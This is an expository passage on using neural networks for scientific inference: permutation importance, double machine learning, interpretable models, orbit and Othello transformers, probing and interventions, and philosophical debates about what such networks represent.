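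Permutation importance, the accuracy a model loses when the values of one input are shuffled among the records, has the same weakness. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that includes sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy marks some men as pregnant, so the result depends on the model's predictions for pregnant men as much as on those for pregnant women.

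Hooker and Mentch measured the consequences in a simulation with ten inputs and a known linear formula. Five of the inputs had a coefficient of 1, and two of these had a correlation of 0.9. Neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees) trained on 2,000 records ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. When all the inputs were independent, the rankings were correct. Linear regressions ranked the inputs correctly in both cases, because a straight line continues in the same way where there are no data. More data reduced the bias but did not remove it at high correlations. Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining the model without an input, or shuffling the input only among otherwise similar records.

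Researchers are still working on practical ways to do the latter. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) compares three new strategies for avoiding impossible data, such as records of retired children. One converts the input values to a normal distribution, changes them slightly and converts them back, which keeps the new records much closer to real ones. If the dependence between the inputs has a mathematical form called a Gaussian copula, the new records follow exactly the same distribution as the originals. The restricted measures were much better than unrestricted ones at identifying the variables that had generated the data. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that when the dependence is more complicated, producing realistic records can be harder than the original prediction problem.

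Unrealistic inputs are still useful for learning about the model itself. A bank's auditor might change only the sex of a loan applicant to see whether the decision changes, even if such an applicant is improbable. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish this kind of audit from scientific inference. The auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or legal standards, while the scientist trusts it and hopes to learn something new.

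*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes a similar distinction for methods that divide a prediction among the inputs. In the invented school, the model with coefficients −1 and 0 does not use the number of topics not understood, so an auditor should conclude that this number has no influence on the model. A scientist should conclude that, among the students, each additional topic not understood goes with a score half a point lower.

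A scientist has to audit a model before trusting it. Rudin, a computer scientist, describes a network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed on some of the images. The word refers to the X-ray machine, and hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move. The association between the word and disease was therefore probably real, but it reflected how hospitals work rather than what disease looks like in the lungs.

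### Keeping one parameter and leaving the rest to the network

Often a scientist wants a single number, such as how much an hour of tutoring adds to a test score, and needs the other variables only to make the comparison fair. In double machine learning, that number remains an ordinary parameter, and a flexible model takes care of the rest. The method comes from *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016). Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, explain it with the equation

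$$Y = \theta D + g(X) + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $D$ is the variable of interest, $X$ contains the other variables and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The parameter $\theta$ is how much $Y$ changes with each unit of $D$ when $X$ stays the same. The function $g$ can have any shape, and nobody needs to interpret it. Statisticians call it a nuisance function.

The obvious approach is to train a network to approximate $g$, subtract its predictions from $Y$, and regress what is left on $D$. But if the network's errors are related to $D$, they distort $\theta$ much as an omitted variable does. Double machine learning instead uses two predictions. One model predicts the outcome from $X$, and another predicts $D$ from $X$. Averaging the equation over everyone with the same $X$ and subtracting the result from the original removes $g$ altogether:

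$$Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \theta\,\big(D - \mathbb{E}[D \mid X]\big) + \varepsilon$$

The researcher then regresses the errors of the first model on the errors of the second. If $\hat\ell$ is the prediction of the outcome and $\hat r$ the prediction of $D$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \big(D_i - \hat r(X_i)\big)\big(Y_i - \hat\ell(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i \big(D_i - \hat r(X_i)\big)^2}$$

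In the invented school, scores follow $3D - 2X$, where $D$ is hours of tutoring and $X$ is the number of topics a student doesn't understand. Suppose students with six such topics get three hours of tutoring on average. Their expected score is $9 - 12 = -3$. A student with four hours, one more than expected, scores 0, which is 3 points above the expected score, and a student with two hours, one fewer than expected, scores −6, which is 3 points below it. Both comparisons give the correct effect of 3 points per hour, whereas the simple regression on tutoring gave −1.

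The two predictions don't have to be perfect, because their errors affect $\hat\theta$ only through products of two errors, a property called Neyman orthogonality. Halving the errors of both models therefore cuts the resulting error in $\hat\theta$ to about a quarter, while in the obvious approach it would only halve.

The method also requires cross-fitting. A flexible model can partly memorise the records it was trained on, and its errors on those records are then misleadingly small. So the researcher divides the data into, say, five parts, trains the models on four, calculates the errors on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. Ahrens and colleagues simulated a related problem in which the true parameter was zero. With boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, the estimates averaged 0.37 without cross-fitting, and none of the 95% confidence intervals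 contained the true value. With cross-fitting, the average was −0.02 and 96% of the intervals contained the true value.

These confidence intervals are valid only under several assumptions. $D$ must vary among people with the same $X$. If every student with six misunderstood topics had exactly three hours of tutoring, we would have nothing to compare. The predictions must also improve fast enough as the sample size $n$ grows. A common benchmark is that their typical error falls faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which means it more than halves when the sample becomes 16 times as large. No known method achieves this if the nuisance functions depend on many variables and can have any shape. Finally, $\theta$ is a causal effect only if $X$ includes everything that influences both $D$ and $Y$, and we cannot check this from the data.

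Ahrens and colleagues apply the method to Amazon's online labour market MTurk, where employers post small tasks. They ask whether better-paid tasks find workers faster. The other characteristics of a task include its title and description, which a language model converts into lists of numbers. Using 258,352 postings, they compare 12 ways of making the two predictions. The estimates of $\theta$ range from −3.9 to 2.1, and both extremes come from neural networks:

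| Prediction method | Variance explained in time to fill a task (%) | Variance explained in pay (%) | Estimates of $\theta$ | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three neural networks | 1 to 4 | 3 to 22 | −3.9 to 2.1 | 1.9 to 3.2 |
| Three versions of boosted trees | 85 to 86 | 74 to 75 | −0.06 to −0.04 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

The neural networks predicted so badly that their estimates contain almost no information, and the standard errors are so large that these estimates do not contradict those from the boosted trees. A weighted combination of all 12 methods gave −0.054, so raising the pay by 10% would shorten the wait for a worker by about half a percent. Both $\theta$ and its margin of error describe this market, although they depend on a language model and hundreds of decision trees that nobody has interpreted. Ahrens and colleagues advise researchers to try several prediction methods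 and to treat large disagreements between them as a warning.

Images can serve the same purpose as text. For example, the size of a kidney stone influences both which treatment doctors choose and how well the patient recovers, and it is visible in a scan. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler, 2025) studies when the activations of a network trained on other images can replace the scan. Those activations are not identifiable, since the next layer can undo any invertible mixing of them. But the estimate of $\theta$ needs only the information they contain, which invertible mixing does not change. If the outcome depends on $z_1$ alone, and a network stores $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$ instead of $z_1$ and $z_2$, then $z_1$ can still be recovered as half the sum of the two stored numbers.

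Mixing affects the choice of prediction method. In the example, a rule that used only one number needs two after mixing. Schulte and colleagues therefore argue against methods that assume only a few activations matter, and against decision trees, which use one number at a time. They show that neural networks can learn fast enough from such activations under certain conditions. Boosted trees did far better in the MTurk study, however, so particular networks may not meet those conditions.

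The method gives biased estimates when the variable of interest is itself visible in the image. *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data* (2026) considers how a visual attribute of an advertisement affects consumers' engagement. To measure the effect of a smile, for example, a researcher has to compare pictures that are alike in other respects. But a network's summary of the whole picture also includes the smile, so adjusting for that summary removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure and can introduce further bias. The paper proposes a modified method that uses deepfakes.

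### Associations, causes and mechanisms

Double machine learning can estimate an effect because the researcher supplies assumptions about causes. A network trained only to predict an outcome represents associations. In the invented school, the network's conditional partial dependence curve has a slope of −1, the same as the simple regression, so it is just as misleading about the effect of tutoring.

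Under stronger assumptions, the ordinary partial dependence plot can answer the causal question, so it is not simply a worse version of the conditional plot. Suppose the number of topics not understood is the only common cause of tutoring and scores, and enough students depart from the usual pattern for the network to learn the formula $3x_1 - 2x_2$. The ordinary plot then has a slope of 3, which is the true effect of tutoring. Its slope depends on predictions for unusual students, and it describes the school only if the data include such students and no common cause is missing.

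Scientists often want to know the mechanism behind an effect as well as its size. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no explanation of a network can establish this mechanism on its own. Scientists judge a network's reliability by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and they judge an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the network. Neither comparison involves how the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Even a perfect explanation of a network that predicts perfectly would therefore not show whether the network and the phenomenon work alike, since they could produce the same results in different ways, just as the two XOR networks give the same answers by different calculations.

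Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis, but only with support from outside the model, such as an established theory, evidence from a better understood system or an experiment. The *MDM4* experiment that followed P-NET's ranking provided this kind of support. Freiesleben and colleagues claim only to recover associations, so Oh and Jin's argument does not refute the five steps. It is an objection to the common practice of describing such results as if they revealed causes or mechanisms.

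The five steps face a more basic difficulty with images, sound and text, because the question has to be about the network's inputs. A Portuguese grade is both an input and something an educator cares about. In a photograph the inputs are pixels, but a biologist might want to know how a disease is related to the shape of a cell, which is spread over thousands of pixels in a different way in every picture. Freiesleben and colleagues say that someone must first translate such concepts into pixels, and that these translations are notoriously difficult to find. Another network might supply one, but the scientist would then have to check that network too.

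### Whether to use an interpretable model instead

This effort would be unnecessary if a readable model predicted equally well. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such a model often exists, at least when the data is a table of meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results improved performance more than the choice of algorithm did, because the team noticed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

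Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors into account. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. A program that searches for short lists of rules found this alternative, which predicts an arrest within two years if any of the following is true:

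- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County in Florida, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. To find them, the program minimised

$$\text{share of wrong predictions} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, for example, another rule is worth including only if it corrects at least 1% of the predictions. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but it took less than a minute for these data.

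Rudin also objects to the usual way of explaining a complicated model, which is to build a simpler one that imitates it. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it in the remaining cases. Even a close imitation may use different variables. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so the linear model could have matched the scores even if COMPAS never used race directly.

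The COMPAS example is weak evidence against neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS, and it is not a machine-learning model, so we can infer little from its accuracy about how well a network would do. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if the company published it. In the grades example, the network predicted clearly better than a regression with several inputs, although those data are also a table of meaningful variables. A better interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a generalized additive model, might have closed the gap, but Freiesleben and colleagues did not report trying either.

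Freiesleben and colleagues agree that scientists would ideally always use models whose parts have a meaning. But they argue that for more and more problems nobody knows how to build an accurate model of this kind, and that an interpretable but inaccurate model may lead to wrong conclusions about the phenomenon. Rudin accepts that a black box can show how much accuracy is possible, but suspects that a good interpretable model could usually find the same patterns. The disagreement is empirical, and the answer may differ between tables of patient records and microscope images.

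The objection to imitations applies less to property descriptors. A conditional partial dependence curve is an average of the network's predictions and is not meant to reproduce how the network calculates them. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Rudin is also mainly concerned with decisions about individuals, where a defendant or a judge needs to know how the system reached its result. A scientist studying how two grades are related does not need to know this, as long as the predictions are accurate for real students.

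## Whether accurate prediction shows that a network has captured a system's laws

Very accurate predictions do not by themselves show that a network contains the laws of the system, even spread over many weights. Planetary orbits show why, because there are two ways to predict them. With Kepler's laws, one fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions and projects its motion along that ellipse, without considering forces. With Newton's theory, one calculates the force on the planet at each moment and works out the motion from that. Both give accurate orbits, but only Newton's theory also answers questions about forces.

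### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The network received the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months and learned to predict the next ones. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

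The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it further to output the force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. A much simpler method did well when given the true positions, velocities and masses. It based each answer on the two most similar examples.

To see what law the network's forces implied, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on thousands of systems with one planet each and applied symbolic regression to the predicted strength of the force. They did this for five samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different formulas, including

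$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \sin\!\Big(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\Big)$$

The first equation does not contain the distance, and none of the five resembles Newton's law. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from the simpler method's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. If no short formula describes that function, symbolic regression may return a different bad approximation for each sample. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the forces the network predicts do not follow Newton's law than that the network has several laws.

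A planet's mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so the force cannot be calculated from the positions alone, which might make the task unfair. But the fine-tuning data included two true forces from every test system, which could make up for the missing mass. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so that both masses affected the motion. The implied law was still wrong, with a force proportional to $m_1/e^r$.

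### The inductive bias probe

A network might have learned quantities other than force, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a network extends a few examples to new cases. It relies on the idea of a system's state, the facts that determine what can happen next. For a planet and its star, the state consists of their relative position, relative velocity and masses. In a board game like Othello, it is the arrangement of the pieces.

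The researchers invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state, fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each, and compare the copies' answers on new inputs. If the network has learned the state, each copy should give the same answer to two inputs with the same state. In Othello, the state is the board, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same one. Each task assigns 0 or 1 to every board at random, and the network sees only the moves.

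For two sequences $x$ and $x'$ that lead to the boards $s(x)$ and $s(x')$, the probe measures how well the network's answers $\hat m$ respect and distinguish states:

$$\text{respecting} = P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid s(x)=s(x')\big)$$
$$\text{distinguishing} = 1 - P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid s(x)\neq s(x')\big)$$

Both measures are necessary, since a network that always outputs 1 respects states perfectly but does not distinguish them at all. Even a network that represented every board correctly would give two different boards the same output half the time, because the labels are random. Vafa and colleagues therefore report scores rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

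Five kinds of network trained on 20 million Othello games all chose a legal move more than 99% of the time. The table compares them with networks that started the invented tasks with random weights.

| Network | Respecting boards, random weights | Respecting boards, trained on games | Distinguishing boards, random weights | Distinguishing boards, trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
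| LSTM (an older recurrent design) | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Learning the game did not make the transformer better at respecting boards and made it worse at distinguishing them. This is partly because the transformer tends to confuse boards with the same legal moves. It scored 0.458 at distinguishing such boards, compared with 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. This is understandable, because a network only needs to know which moves are legal to predict a legal one.

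The transformer had still learned a good deal about the board. After fine-tuning, the version trained on games was right 95.6% of the time about which player had more pieces, compared with 75.4% for the version that started from random weights. The transformer's scores for respecting and distinguishing boards also depend on how many examples each invented task contains. As Vafa and colleagues raised the number from 10 to 500, the score for respecting boards fell from 0.862 to 0.578, while the score for distinguishing them rose from 0.363 to 0.853.

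Orbits vary continuously, so the probe produces a curve instead of two scores. It measures how well the network's answer for one orbit predicts its answer for another, and compares this with the same measure for a model that knows the true state. If the network generalized from examples the same way as that model, the curve would be a straight line at 45 degrees. Vafa and colleagues used 100 tasks of 100 examples each, and the transformer's curve was far from that line. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

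These results describe the network after fine-tuning, so they leave open whether it calculates forces internally while predicting orbits but fails to use them for a new task.

### How Newtonian forces appeared

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found a problem with its input. The network receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins rather than as an ordinary number, and each bin has its own list of 768 numbers, which are random at the start of training. The lists for neighbouring bins therefore start out no more alike than those for distant bins, and the network has to learn from data which positions are close together. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of the lists explained 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and the points of a circular orbit broke up into four blurred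 clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can hardly calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

Liu and colleagues made three changes, using a simpler data set with one planet per system:

- They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins.
- During training they added random noise to the earlier positions. The network then learned to cope with its own small errors, which had sent the predicted planets into the sun or off to infinity.
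- They limited the network to the last two positions, instead of up to 100.

With the first two changes, the network predicted better than the best version that used bins, but it mainly tracked the shape of the orbit. Newtonian forces appeared clearly only with the third change. Liu and colleagues measured this by searching the activations throughout the network for the linear combination that best matched each quantity.

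| Positions available to the network | Variation in the force explained (%) | Variation in the shape of the ellipse explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 90 | 99.8 |
| 2 | 99.9 | About 90 |

A network that can see 100 positions can work out the ellipse and continue it. Two positions are not enough to determine an ellipse without knowing how gravity acts. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

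$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where $a$ is the acceleration. The ball that rolls $t^2$ metres in $t$ seconds is 1 metre down the slope after one second and 4 metres after two. At a constant speed it would reach 7 metres after three seconds. Its acceleration of 2 metres per second squared adds the missing 2 metres, for a total of 9. To predict a planet's next position from the last two, a network likewise has to account for the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

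The network with the Newtonian forces predicted orbits less accurately than the one with the ellipses, because predictions based on an orbit's last two points are more sensitive to noise than predictions based on the whole orbit. A designer who chose between the networks by prediction error would have rejected the Newtonian one.

The simpler data also made the law easier to find. The star had the same mass in every system, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In the data that Vafa and colleagues used, the star's mass varied and cannot be worked out from two positions. Liu and colleagues also looked for forces in the activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested what a network did with a new task, and a network could pass one test but fail the other.

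### Information that a network contains but does not use

The method that Liu and colleagues used is called linear probing. Given the activations $h$ of a layer, one fits a weighted sum

$$w \cdot h + b$$

to a real quantity, such as a force, and checks how well it predicts that quantity in new cases. Probes have found many real variables in this way. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts how researchers recovered the board from the activations of Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves. Early successes needed nonlinear probes. Linear probes also worked once the researchers described each square as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

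A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the variable, because the probe itself may have learned to produce the answer. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this, in which researchers give each word a random label. If a probe can learn those labels as well as the real ones, it is probably memorising words. The network may also retain information without using it.

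To find out whether a network uses a variable, researchers change the variable inside the network and observe the output. They may remove the direction that the probe found or replace its value with one from another input. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, did the latter with a network that predicts the next state of a swinging pendulum. A pendulum's energy stays the same as it swings, and a linear probe read it from the activations almost perfectly. Let $u$ be the direction of the probe, scaled to length 1, and let $h$ and $h'$ be the activations for two states of the pendulum. The researchers replaced $h$ with

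$$h + u\,(u\cdot h' - u\cdot h)$$

This gives the first state the second state's value along $u$ and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged. If the network used the energy, its output should change in step with the difference in energy between the two states, but the correlation was −0.01. When Liao and Cao instead trained a new output on the same activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends on its energy, the correlation was 0.97. The information was usable, but predicting the pendulum's next state did not require it, because that state follows directly from the current angle and speed.

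They found the same pattern for a planet's orbit. A probe explained 80% of the variation in the energy, but changing the energy had almost no effect on the predicted next state, with a correlation of −0.02. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports that the energy in a network's simulated trajectories can vary thousands of times as much as in the correct ones, even when the motion looks approximately right. This ratio overstates the error because the energy in a correct simulation hardly varies.

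An intervention that has no effect is also inconclusive. Liao and Cao note that a network may store several copies of a quantity, so changing one leaves the others intact. The probe may also have found the wrong direction. Earlier research showed that language models use directions that represent people's birth years, and *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses this case to test probes. If changing the direction that a probe found does not change the predicted year, the probe must be at fault. Conversely, a network may use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in the middle layers of a network that counts objects in pictures. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the picture that contained objects, but changing the activations there had little effect on the answer.

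When researchers changed the board encoded in Othello-GPT's activations, the predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on the altered board. The pendulum's energy fails this test. The Othello result is compatible with the poor scores from the inductive bias probe, because a network can use a board to choose its next move without relying on it when it learns an unrelated task from 100 examples. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a relation between activations represents a relation between things only if some operation in the network uses it. By this standard, Othello-GPT represents the board, but the pendulum network may not represent the pendulum's energy.

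Nobody has yet applied this test to the forces that Liu and colleagues found. One could double the force represented in the activations and check whether the planet's predicted path bends more sharply towards the sun.

A network might also mirror a system without a separate direction for any familiar quantity. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define what this would require for agents that act in an environment and predict the results internally. Let $f$ be the real change from one state to the next, $h$ the translation of a state into activations, and $\hat f$ the network's internal prediction. Leaving out the agent's actions, the main condition is

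$$\hat f(h(s)) = h(f(s))$$

To capture a system's laws, a network must meet two conditions. Translating the system's state into activations and then predicting must give the same result as letting the system change and then translating its new state. Different states must also have different activations, or a network could meet the first condition by giving every state the same activations.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of agent on simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. Some agents that learned from images performed well even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. One of these, TD-MPC2, also had components that directly estimated which actions would succeed. When the researchers removed those components, so that the agent planned with its internal predictions alone, its performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks. The components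 had been compensating for a poor model of the environment. However, these results concern success at control, and an agent can control a pendulum without predicting its motion accurately.

### Is the obstacle the link, the network or the idealization?

Philosophers disagree about what prevents scientists from learning a system's laws from such networks. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes a common argument that a model seems to provide understanding of its target only if people can understand the model itself. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan rejects this argument and mainly blames "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence linking the model to the phenomenon.

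Sullivan's example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin stand for two groups of people on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board soon becomes segregated. Running the model by hand or in a different programming language doesn't change how well one understands segregation. But until surveys suggested that preferences for similar neighbours do influence where people live, the model showed only how segregation could arise.

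Sullivan applies the same reasoning to two equally opaque medical networks. One recognises skin cancer from photographs, and doctors already have strong evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. The other predicts diseases from patients' records, and it is much less clear why the patterns it finds should matter. Sullivan concludes that the first network provides more understanding, although people know no more about its weights.

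The orbit experiments support part of this view. Researchers knew every weight of the transformer without learning about gravity from them, and could judge its forces only because they already knew Newton's law. But the link between the inputs and the phenomenon was as certain as it could be, since the data came from a simulation of known physics. The networks with 2 and 100 positions had the same subject and the same kind of data, so Liu and colleagues had to examine the activations to find out which of them tracked forces. Some of the evidence for a link must therefore come from the network itself. Sullivan partly allows for this by requiring some high-level knowledge of what a model responds to, for example to rule out a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them.

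Florian Boge distinguishes between how a network learns and what it has learned about the data, either of which people may not know. One can investigate the second without the first. In 2018 Spencer Chang and colleagues trained networks to detect hypothetical particles in simulated collisions, then adjusted the data so that a chosen physical quantity no longer carried any information. For one kind of particle, removing the mass was enough to make detection fail. For another, they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which particles emerge. They learned what the networks relied on without studying the weights, but they had to know which quantities to remove.

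Boge thinks the difficulty is greatest when a network finds something for which scientists do not yet have a concept. The network would then succeed for good reasons that nobody can state. Boge calls this gap between scientific success and human understanding the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language.

The experiments support Boge on this point. Every successful probe looked for something people had already thought of, such as a force, an ellipse, an energy or a board. In Othello-GPT, simple probes worked only after researchers guessed that the network represents pieces as "mine" and "theirs". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have to know in advance what to look for. Symbolic regression doesn't require a guess about the law, but it produced only nonsensical formulas from the transformer's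 forces. None of this shows that the unexplained part of a network contains a discovery, though. The transformer's workings were as obscure as if it had found a new theory of gravity, but its forces were wrong.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that networks represent their targets, but only as highly idealized models. One such model is the lattice gas, which physicists have used to simulate fluids. It uses discrete time steps and a grid, so most of its parts correspond to nothing in a real fluid, yet it reproduces the large-scale flow correctly. Duede sees no good reason to believe that a network's units or weights stand for particular aspects of its target. Retraining the network or changing one weight can alter what every unit contributes, so a unit's content would be too unstable to interpret.

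The transformer trained by Vafa and colleagues fits this description well. It reproduces the large-scale pattern of an orbit, but anyone who treats its inner workings as a description of gravity will be misled. The network that is given only two positions fits it less clearly, because there is reason to believe that a direction across many of its activations, rather than a unit or a weight, tracks a real force. Duede's claim about what one may assume of networks in general still holds, because the force appeared in this network only after its designers had changed it to make that likely.

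Comparing networks to idealized models can also make the networks seem safer to rely on than they are. The physicists who built the lattice gas chose its distortions and know which questions they cannot use it to answer, whereas nobody chose the distortions in the orbit network. The network's excellent predictions of position did not reveal that its forces were wrong.
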